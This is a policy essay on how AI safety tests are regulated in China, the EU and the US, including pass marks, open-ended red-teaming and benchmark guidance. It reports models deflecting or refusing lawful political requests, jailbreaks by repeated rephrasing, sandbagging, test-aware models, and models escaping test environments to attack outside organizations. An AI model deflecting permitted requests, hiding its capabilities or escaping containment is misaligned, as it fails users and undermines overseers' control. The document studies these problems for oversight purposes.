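The limit on over-refusal is probably the most valuable safeguard. Without it, a model that refused everything would score 100% on the questions it should refuse. It would also do very well on the 90% test, because a refusal contains hardly any of the listed risks. The questions that a model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by blocking every mention of China.

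Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarizes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report on a "cottage industry" of agencies that work like test-preparation services, helping companies train chatbots to pass the test. Shanghai's Xuhui District also offered up to 1.25 million yuan in a 2025 tender document, *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务竞争性磋商文件*, for a contractor to train local AI companies in the rules, guide them through filing and regularly test the safety of their algorithms.

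None of this proves that companies are cheating. A good agency might find real faults and show a small company how to fix them, and the Xuhui contract includes continuing tests as well as help with paperwork. To show that coaching inflates scores, researchers would have to compare coached and uncoached models on questions that neither the agencies nor the companies had seen, and they don't appear to have done so.

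Companies may want coaching partly because the official review is opaque. In a July 2024 Financial Times article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, an employee of a Hangzhou AI company said that a special CAC team had carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed without getting a clear reason, asked its peers for advice and made adjustments that involved "a bit of guessing". It passed on the second try, after a process that took months. The article also mentions organizations that were already helping companies through the review.

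This is a single anonymous account that predates the national standard, but it shows that a published pass mark doesn't always make a result easy to interpret. The company knew roughly what score it needed but didn't understand its failure well enough to act on it. The account also shows why calculating the odds of passing over repeated attempts overstates the role of luck in official audits. The company changed its model between attempts, so its eventual pass may reflect a real change in behavior, and months of delay discourage retakes. Companies can repeat in-house tests without that delay.

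### Deflections in place of refusals

Both reference figures for refusals depend on what testers count as a refusal, which the standard doesn't define. A chatbot can withhold help without refusing, for example by directing the user to an official channel or by giving a little help among many qualifications.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones and two smaller models that anyone can download. Its main experiment used 216 political requests and 12 non-political ones for comparison. Each came from an ordinary citizen who wanted help with something lawful and nonviolent, such as organizing a petition or researching a pension reform.

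The political requests covered 18 topics. Within each topic, they differed only in whether they supported or opposed the government, whether they involved organizing other people or working alone, and whether they concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. When the researchers asked in English, the Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of otherwise identical requests about foreign countries. Kimi, for instance, supplied a plan for a petition in Canada but steered the user toward official channels when the request was about Chinese cities.

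The researchers then repeated the experiment on the Chinese models in Chinese. Deflections made up 23.0% of the political answers, compared with 2.2% in English. Counting only outright refusals would therefore miss a large share of the cases in which a Chinese-speaking user got no real help. It would also weaken the limit on over-refusal, because a model could deflect many reasonable questions and still stay under 5%.

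The 23% figure can't be used to tell how many models would break the 5% limit, because the researchers wrote their own requests instead of drawing on a bank built for the standard. A company might put some of these requests in its bank of questions to refuse. The figure also depends on coding by two AI reviewers. Their agreed labels for the main results closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480 responses, but the Chinese-language coding is still preliminary.

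The study also does not show that regulation caused the deflections. Chinese and American models differ in their training data, their design and the laws that apply to them. American models also refused 23% of requests concerning China and none concerning foreign countries. Developers may have taught their models to deflect so as to satisfy a limit on refusals, or the habit may have come from Chinese text in the training data. Liu and colleagues did rule out one explanation for excessive caution in general, that the models cannot recognize harmless requests. In English, the Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone. But when asked in Chinese to classify such requests instead of helping with them, three of the four models correctly labeled 95% as harmless in that respect.

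Omission is harder still to count. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from several countries about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of more than 156,000 responses were refusals. The researchers also looked for facts that most models mentioned but a given model left out, such as an accusation of war crimes. They found that models usually either refused or omitted facts, and rarely did both. The method treats the majority's answer as correct, which is questionable, but it detects behavior that the 5% limit does not measure.

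A refusal rate is also a poor guide to how a model responds to persistent users. Liu and colleagues took a separate set of requests that Chinese models had refused in English and used software to rephrase each one up to 64 times without changing its purpose. They got the content in 74.5% of cases, again based on preliminary coding. Across all the models they tested, those that refused most often were no harder to get around. A model could therefore clear the 95% mark on plainly worded questions and still provide the content to a user who kept rephrasing. The standard requires providers to monitor for malicious inputs, but it sets no score for resisting them.

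### Have the pass marks crowded out open-ended research?

There is little direct evidence either way, because nobody appears to have published figures on how much time and money Chinese companies and institutes spent on open-ended safety work before and after February 2024. Even ordinary test results are scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and nine had results available by launch. The companies may have tested far more in private. The standard requires them to tell users about a service's limitations, but not to publish their scores.

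The official list of risks has influenced what some researchers measure. *JailBench* (2025), a Chinese test of how models respond to attempts to get around their safeguards, started with a version of the official requirements and went beyond them, expanding the scheme to 40 categories with help from experts in security and linguistics. This open-ended work might not have happened without the rule.

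Other Chinese researchers are studying issues that the pass marks don't cover. In *M3-SafetyBench*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues criticize existing safety tests for concentrating on a single method of attack or a narrow type of task. Their funding came partly from a research fund backed by Ant Group, one of the companies that helped draft the standard. But they propose another benchmark, so their work isn't evidence that exploratory research is thriving. A more relevant example is a South China Morning Post report, relayed by RIA Novosti in *Китайские ученые предупредили об опасности проверки безопасности ИИ-модели* (2026), in which Chinese scientists warn that safety checks become less trustworthy if a model knows how its test results will affect the training of later versions. That concern calls for research into how models reason about tests, which doesn't count toward any pass mark in the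 standard.

The standards committee, TC260, has moved beyond chatbot content. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, discusses automated cyberattacks and the possibility that self-improving AI will develop in ways humans can't predict or control. It also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. The framework doesn't show how many people are working on these problems, but it is strong evidence that the 31 risks have not limited official attention to political content.

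The economics in the previous section suggests that displacement may be fairly small here. A specialist in network intrusion has few skills useful for checking answers about Party history, so the two kinds of work don't compete much for the same people. Companies that hire an agency also separate the measured work from their own researchers' jobs, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended. Displacement could be larger at a small startup if the few employees who understand safety spend months guessing why a model failed an audit, which leaves them less time to investigate anything else.

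China may soon provide a better test of these guesses. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building another safety benchmark, which will cover problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Researchers could compare open-ended work on those problems before and after the benchmark takes effect.

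## Can a rule require open-ended testing and still be enforced?

The European Union has taken nearly the opposite approach to China's public pass marks. The Safety and Security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most advanced models to test them rigorously and look for problems that nobody predicted. It sets no pass mark or fixed questions. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of methods a company might use. Whichever methods the company chooses, every full assessment must include some "open-ended testing" to find unexpected behavior, the limits of what a model can do and "emergent properties", traits that nobody designed into it.

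An official can count how many answers pass a test but can't easily tell whether open-ended testing was done well. If officials can enforce a requirement for such testing anyway, regulators may not need fixed questions or pass marks.

Signing the voluntary Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta isn't on the list, so it would have to show compliance some other way. The Act's duties began to apply in August 2025. According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing them only on August 2, 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

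Key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for a company's commitments, might have made compliance easier to measure. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left them out, said not to expect them in the final version, and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Fixed targets could have tied companies to methods that soon went out of date. Reporting duties avoid that problem, but officials then have to judge quality from what companies tell them.

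### Rigor in place of a score

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Samwald and colleagues define internal validity to mean that results are as accurate as science allows within the test setting. A company might show this by using large samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, or reading the records of what the model did. External validity means that the results are a fair guide to behavior outside the test. Disclosures like AISI's warning that its simulated network had no defenders help readers assess external validity.

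Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. A company can show this by having an independent team repeat the work, or by securely giving the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, the means to repeat it.

Open-ended testing can meet this last requirement when an attack succeeds, because another team can replay the attack if the red team saved its prompts, settings and model version. A search that found nothing is harder to judge, because replaying the failed attempts would only confirm that those attempts fail. An official reading the report might not be able to tell whether the model is safe or the red team didn't search hard enough.

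The Code is more demanding about elicitation. Companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of "sandbagging", when a model deliberately hides what it can do. Their testing has to match at least the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, as well as the tools that ordinary users will probably give it. For example, a company worried about a criminal gang breaking into a hospital's network has to test the model with a harness if such a gang could build or buy one. Booz Allen's first test of Claude Sonnet 5, which used no supporting software, would probably not meet this standard.

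However, the company writes the scenario, and if it imagines a lone amateur instead of a gang, it can justify much weaker elicitation. In the Code's section on protecting models from theft, Samwald and colleagues describe non-state attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The elicitation rules have no comparable description. Adding one would give officials something to check without prescribing any test questions.

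The Code does include some figures on how companies should do the work:

| Subject | What the Code asks for | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended testing | A search for unexpected behavior, capability limits and emergent properties | None |
| Elicitation | Effort that matches likely misusers and expected use | None |
| Staff | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk | A relevant PhD, a recognized test design or three years' experience, as indications |
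| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyze the tests | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods, as an example |
| Access | The model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with fewest safeguards, as appropriate | None |
| Reporting | All results relevant to understanding the risk, with samples | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation |

These figures cover people, time and paperwork. They don't specify how much effort should go to open-ended work, so a company could spend 19 days running benchmarks and only the 20th on open-ended testing.

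Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release, with the same standard of access and time. A company can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. A company that goes without outside evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

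After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access. It may not train its models on their test questions without permission or retaliate against them for publishing, as long as they follow certain rules. It can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These protections could help open-ended research a lot, because they don't require outside evaluators to agree on a fixed set of tests first.

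### How benchmarks return through an exemption

A company can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it treats as a safe reference. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions, which apply separately to each risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. It must not know of any difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. A company that qualifies also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release.

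Under the Code, a model can serve as the reference without having had an outside evaluation. Any model that was on the market before July 2025 can qualify if the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer model qualifies if it has gone through the full risk assessment. If a model later loses its status as a reference, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

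When a low capability score helps a company avoid work, the company has an incentive to under-elicit. The Code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation on these benchmarks and by making companies justify the comparison to the AI Office. But the company still chooses which benchmarks are relevant, and an equal score on a saturated benchmark is weak evidence of equal capability.

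The margin of error matters more than it may seem. Suppose a new model and its reference are equally capable, and a company compares them on five benchmarks of 200 questions each. If both get about half the answers right, the gap between their scores will typically be about 5 percentage points by chance alone. A strict rule that the new model must never score higher would exempt it only about 3% of the time, since it has roughly an even chance of coming out ahead on each benchmark. The company could tolerate a gap of up to some number of points, with these results if the errors are independent:

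| Tolerated gap | Equally capable model gets the exemption | Model that is truly 5 points better on all five gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 42% | 3% |
| 10 points | 89% | 42% |

A 10-point gap is hard to call negligible, but the Code sets no numerical threshold. It requires companies to include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which should weigh against tolerating large gaps. The better solution is to ask more questions or run the benchmarks several times, so that chance produces smaller gaps.

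A good argument for the exemption is that specialists are scarce, and a company releasing a small, cheap version of an existing model probably shouldn't occupy a red team for a month. If a quick benchmark can screen out models that add no new danger, experts can spend their time on the ones that might. This works only if the benchmarks detect the dangers that matter. A model could score no higher on hacking and biology questions and still have a new tendency to deceive its users, which the company would have to notice some other way.

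### How would an official find a breach?

Some breaches would be easy to prove, such as submitting no report, or releasing a new model without using or looking for outside evaluators. But most of the Code's technical duties depend on the phrase "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". A company therefore can't defend a weak test just by pointing out that its rivals use the same one.

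To prove that a company's testing was inadequate, an official would probably need to show that a better technique existed when the company ran its tests, that the company could have used it, and that it would have changed the result in a way that mattered. The official could start with the report that companies send to the AI Office before release, in which they must explain how they elicited the model's capabilities, how they scored the tests and what access each team had. The AI Office can also compare reports from different companies. If four developers gave their models hacking tools and a fifth did not, the fifth would need to explain why.

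The five random samples help less than the written explanation. If a software fault spoiled half the runs in an evaluation, five samples would reveal at least one bad run about 97% of the time. If it spoiled one run in ten, the chance would fall to 41%, and the official would need 29 samples to raise it to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more, and companies must include any record that materially affects their understanding of a risk, though they decide which records do.

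Public reports give some idea of how this might work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI companies disclosed with the Code's elicitation rules. It credits Anthropic, for example, with reporting flexible token limits in its hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "pass@5" results in some tests related to weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds 20% of the time on a single try would score about 67%. Such a disclosure shows that the company gave the model more chances, but not whether better prompts or further training would have raised the score again. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) makes a similar comparison for outside testing. Both predate the Commission's enforcement powers, and four of the eight companies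 (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) aren't on the list of signatories.

The European Commission can test a model itself instead of relying on reports. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request the same access as a company's own employees, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which should stop the company from learning their questions.

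If these experts doubled the model's success rate at breaking into networks by using a technique that had been public for months before the model's release, that would be strong evidence of under-elicitation. The evidence would be much weaker if the technique appeared after the release. The company could also argue that likely misusers wouldn't have had the skill to use the technique.

A failed search is harder to prosecute. Experts might need only a week to find a dangerous behavior that the company's red team missed, but even good red teams miss things. The case would be stronger if records showed that the team had only two days, or never got the version of the model without safeguards. So officials can probably enforce the conditions for open-ended testing, such as time and access, more easily than its quality.

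Enforcing an open-ended testing rule requires officials who know what the best laboratories are doing. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the Code recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They praised its existing staff but said constant deadlines meant it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development. They also recommended updating the Code regularly, perhaps every two years. A duty to use state-of-the-art methods can stay current without an update, but only if the officials enforcing it keep up with those methods.

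### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has begun using its powers, though it had not opened formal proceedings by December 6, 2026. The first cases started with incidents that companies disclosed, not with a poor evaluation. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

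Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews reporting summarized in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission later asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents, and about claims that new models are getting harder to monitor.

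*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Its spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It isn't clear whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the lab incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

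So far, the Commission has responded to visible harm rather than judging that a company's testing was inadequate. This is understandable, because a hacked company is much better evidence than a disagreement about prompting, but it leaves the most distinctive part of the Code untested. Nobody yet knows whether a company would lose a case for doing too little open-ended testing, or whether a court would accept the Commission's view of the state of the art.

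A penalty might also discourage ambitious tests. Tests that give models powerful tools and realistic targets reveal more than quizzes do, but the models can do more damage if they escape. A company that feared a fine might switch to simpler tests, unless officials also punished it for failing to draw out a model's full capabilities. It would do better to improve containment and keep running the realistic tests, and the Code does call for companies to isolate their models.

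The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it meets signatories to help get companies to apply the Code consistently. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting where officials discussed how evidence from real-world use could complement tests done before release. They also discussed clauses in safety frameworks that would let a company change its approach if a competitor released a potentially unsafe model, and said companies should use these only in exceptional circumstances. Neither subject involved standard questions or pass marks. This is modest evidence that the EU is not moving toward the Chinese approach, though a forum like this could eventually produce informal norms that companies treat as a checklist.

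### US states punish broken promises

Three US states rely more heavily on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how they use third parties to check their work. When developers release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days.

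New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish frameworks but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for independent audits. None of these laws prescribes test questions.

California also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about its catastrophic risks or about whether it follows its own framework. A prosecutor may find this ban easier to enforce than a duty to do good science. If a company promised two weeks of expert red-teaming in its framework and staff records showed only three days, the state wouldn't need to prove what state-of-the-art red-teaming looks like.

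The weakness is that a company can protect itself by promising little, since a framework that commits it to "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break. The EU's standard is harder to apply but doesn't depend on how much each company chooses to promise. The two could work well together, with the European rule setting a minimum and a specific public promise giving officials something definite to enforce.

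### Making open-ended work checkable without a fixed test

The simplest way to protect open-ended testing is to guarantee it a set amount of expert time and model access. Regulators can easily verify both without telling experts what to look for. The EU's 20 business days could become a firmer minimum, with part of that time reserved for work without a target score.

A company could satisfy such a rule by hiring people with the right degrees and having them rerun old tests for a month. Officials could make this harder by asking testers what they tried, what they abandoned and what they would have done with more time. The answers wouldn't give officials a clear score, but a whole team would find it difficult to fake them consistently.

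The AI Office is also developing a way to score evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organizations discussed a proposed system for rating qualifications and independence. Such a system would let skilled evaluators choose their own methods, as licensed doctors do, while still giving officials a result they could defend.

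But if evaluators are scored, an organization might collect publications and credentials to raise its score instead of getting better at finding problems. An established firm with a long list of routine tests could outrank a small team that is unusually good at breaking models, and much of the best work may be confidential. The Commission's experts must also pass a separate independence check, which covers any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That should reduce conflicts of interest, but in a field this small it could also exclude some of the people who know the models best.

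Reporting standards are a second option. Under STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developers explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities and how the model's performance compares with a human baseline. An outsider can use these details to judge the test, and the standard doesn't have to dictate what the test contains. The details suit a benchmark better than an open-ended search, for which a useful report would also record the dead ends and how much effort each one took.

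Companies could fill in every heading with standard phrases. A framework text published by METR (2025), which marks the passages that derive from the Code, shows how easy this would be. It includes commitments to "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques" and to open-ended testing that can "discover unexpected behaviors and properties". There's nothing wrong with those commitments, but a company could copy them word for word without changing what its testers do. Raw records are harder to fake, so officials should probably value a complete log of one investigation above a polished summary of ten.

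Third-party auditors could check whether the reports are true. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil society groups and several politicians and researchers complain that the EU's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They call for public capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results and computing use. An auditor could compare a report with internal records, interview the testers and repeat a sample of the work.

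Auditors have reasons to prefer checklists, though. They usually depend on fees from the companies they audit, and they may be blamed for missing a problem. An auditor who confirms that a company completed 40 listed steps has a clear defense if something later goes wrong, while one who says that the red team lacked imagination has to defend a personal judgment. A shared framework like the one *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for could add to the problem, because a more detailed framework makes it easier for auditors to check only what it lists.

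The AI Office is considering an arrangement that leaves more room for judgment. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on "embedded evaluations". Independent evaluators would get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could look for the cause of a surprising result in training data or incident records, which a tester who can only chat with the model can't do.

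A rule could still lead to box-ticking, because a company could comply by giving evaluators desks and little else. Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also come to share its assumptions. The workshop will discuss rotating evaluators, requiring a gap before they take other jobs, and letting them publish what access the company refused. It will also consider how evaluators could widen their scope partway through and who would settle disputes about it. If a company could veto every change of scope, evaluators would have little chance to pursue unexpected findings.

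## Has evaluation work moved toward automated benchmarks?

The EU's code requires open-ended testing, but much of the practical advice governments have published on running tests is about automated ones. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide that covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result. NIST's AI center announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it acknowledged that such tests can't meet every objective. It said they might be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money, and that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

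NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, and nobody has to follow the guide. By early December 2026 NIST had not announced a final version.

### Why the guidance began there

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, followed in July 2026 with a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. Its members are nine countries and the European Union. This document, too, covers only automated evaluations. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, assessments that need specialists to judge professional work, tests of how a model tends to behave, human uplift studies, and open-world evaluations, in which an AI agent attempts a long task in realistic conditions and people study how it went.

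NAAIMES gives practical reasons for starting with automated tests. Software can grade many answers and apply the same test to many models, and new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. These are good reasons, but they don't show that automated tests matter most. The network says it may cover the other methods later and recommends a "layered" approach that combines them.

The document is written for evaluators who use tests someone else has built, and it doesn't cover how to interpret the results. An evaluator could follow it carefully and produce a sound score without learning whether the score means a model is safe to release.

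NAAIMES also warns that deciding to automate can create "selection pressure" toward whatever a machine can easily score. Evaluators may then measure a convenient substitute for what they wanted to know. The network advises them to decide explicitly whether automation suits their purpose, check the software's grades against human judgments on a sample of answers, and treat automated tests as a baseline or a screening tool.

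NAAIMES built its guidance on NIST's draft, so the two documents are not separate evidence of what governments prefer. NIST's AI center had hosted the NAAIMES members in San Diego in December 2025, and in February they published a list of points they agreed on about automated evaluations. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes that consensus as reflecting many of the center's own efforts. NIST's decision about where to start therefore probably strongly influenced the other members.

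The advice also leaves plenty of work for people. Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failed runs, and record every setting they tried. They should refine their prompts on one set of questions and report a score from another, so they don't tune the prompts to the final test. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

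Setting aside some of a benchmark's questions for tuning makes the final score less precise. Suppose a model answers about half of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly. A score from all 200 would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% level. The margin grows to about 13 points if the evaluator keeps only 60 questions for the final score, and to about 15 with only 40. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. But for a benchmark of ordinary size, an evaluator who works hard on elicitation will have a less precise result to give a regulator, unless somebody pays for more questions.

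### What commenters asked NIST to change

NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received on its draft. The comments that are public are mainly those their writers posted, so they may not be typical.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University wanted NIST to pay more attention to whether AI agents are reliable. The comment draws on their study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which included more than 500 benchmark runs. Agents attempted each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped with technical faults such as timeouts but failed when someone reworded a request.

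An average score doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds on the same task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of attempts. One always completes the same 70% of tasks, and the other has a 70% chance on every task. If an evaluator runs each task five times, the first agent will succeed all five times on 70% of the tasks, while the second will do so on only about 17%. The first agent is much easier to use safely because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

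The Princeton researchers argued that reliability fits naturally into automated benchmarks and asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Running every task five times takes about five times as much computing, and testing reworded versions adds more. A team with a fixed budget that followed this advice would have better benchmarks but less left for other work. But the researchers also urged NIST to encourage the release of transcripts, which other people could use for exploratory research.

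Civil rights groups asked for both more benchmarks and more human judgment. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organizations signed, describes how the alliance tried out the draft guidance by testing whether language models steered home buyers toward different houses according to race. By checking the raw data, staff found some invented facts and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The groups therefore wanted tests in high-stakes fields to include human review, red-teaming and field testing. They also wanted NIST to support new benchmarks for housing, lending, criminal justice and several other fields, because existing ones were not designed to detect the kinds of discrimination the law prohibits.

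The alliance also raised a practical problem with repeatability. Its test used a language model as the judge, and if the provider withdrew that model, a second team with the same questions and instructions could not reproduce the grading.

Business groups don't always favor the simplest test either. Commenting on a different NIST draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for adversarial evaluation, including red-teaming, to be "a foundational component rather than an optional appendix." Regulators are also not the only source of demand for clear results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known group called the Box Commons, observes that evaluation results increasingly inform third-party credentialing and insurance underwriting as well as regulatory compliance. An insurer setting a premium needs a clear result for much the same reasons as an official does.

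### What institutes and developers test

Evaluators' actual work is more varied than what guidance tells them to do. A March 2026 presentation by NIST lists four kinds of evaluation at its AI center: automated tests of general abilities such as programming and mathematics, tests of dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, rapid assessments of Chinese models, and tests of how well AI agents resist attack. Leading developers have agreed to waive their terms of service so that the center's staff can try to get around their models' safeguards.

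The same presentation warns that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model will withstand an attacker who adapts. The center responded by building an automated red-teaming system, which generates attacks, keeps the most effective ones and varies them again. It measures the effort needed to break each model, so officials still get a number for comparing models. This testing has no fixed list of attacks, so evaluation can become more automated without relying more on benchmarks.

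The center has also helped create a new benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. (CAISSI, the center's new abbreviation, stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half of the questions correctly. The models often answered a question even after identifying it as possibly dangerous.

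A Scale executive said the government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, which is fairly direct evidence that official demand can determine what a benchmark covers. The executive also said Scale could easily build similar tests in any field the government cared about. Experts curated the questions and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them, so the project used some of the kind of labor that red-teaming needs. But nothing suggests that these people would otherwise have been red-teaming.

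Governments have also made benchmarks easier to run. AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, two free software packages that NAAIMES recommends, come with many public benchmarks already installed. In the multitask model, making tests easier to run encourages evaluators to do more of them, just as raising the reward does.

Government buyers could add to the demand. NIST's center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government buys AI. Scores would help purchasing officers compare bids. In China, Xuhui District's contract to help local companies through filing included regular safety tests. These two cases are too few to establish a trend in what public buyers ask for, and neither shows a buyer refusing to pay for open-ended work.

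NIST has since kept its promise to cover other methods. In August 2026 it published the first public draft of NIST AI 200-2, a framework for designing assessments around an organization's own goals. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) emphasizes flexibility, and *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the standards body ANSI, contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests." In November NIST released a draft on human uplift, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence. The public can comment until February 22, 2027.

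Other NIST projects also go beyond benchmarks. In a 2025 pilot called ARIA, NIST combined model tests, red-teaming and field tests with human users. Mark Przybocki, a NIST official, said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that red-teaming and field testing can reveal effects "not known ahead of time." After three workshops, a NIST report on monitoring AI after release noted repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. NIST also kept improving benchmarks, through a report on their statistics (NIST, *New Report*) and a program that tests models on undisclosed data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

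The order in which the main guidance and pilot results appeared suggests that automated tests came early and other methods are catching up:

| Date | Publication | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NIST's ARIA pilot | Model tests, red-teaming and field tests together |
| January 2026 | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks |
| February 2026 | NAAIMES's points of agreement | Automated evaluations |
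| February 2026 | NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmarks |
| March 2026 | NIST AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release |
| July 2026 | NAAIMES's best-practice document | Automated evaluations |
| August 2026 | NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | Assessments that organizations design themselves |
| November 2026 | NIST SP 2400-801 (draft) | Human uplift |

Four of the five publications from January to July are about automated tests, but neither of the two since then is. With only seven publications, the pattern could easily change.

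Britain's AISI has continued to use a wide range of methods. Since late 2025 it has run its hacking challenges and simulated network, commissioned RAND's uplift study, probed its own computing environment and checked test records for cheating. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reported that its red team had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. This doesn't show how many hours AISI spent on each method, but it would be hard to argue that it has given up expert red-teaming.

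System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also describe a mixture of evaluation methods. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and also published the model's scores on academic exams and benchmarks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, added a long "alignment assessment," in which researchers looked for signs that the model had hidden goals or would deceive its users. They studied transcripts, interviewed the model, examined its internal workings and ran prepared scenarios.

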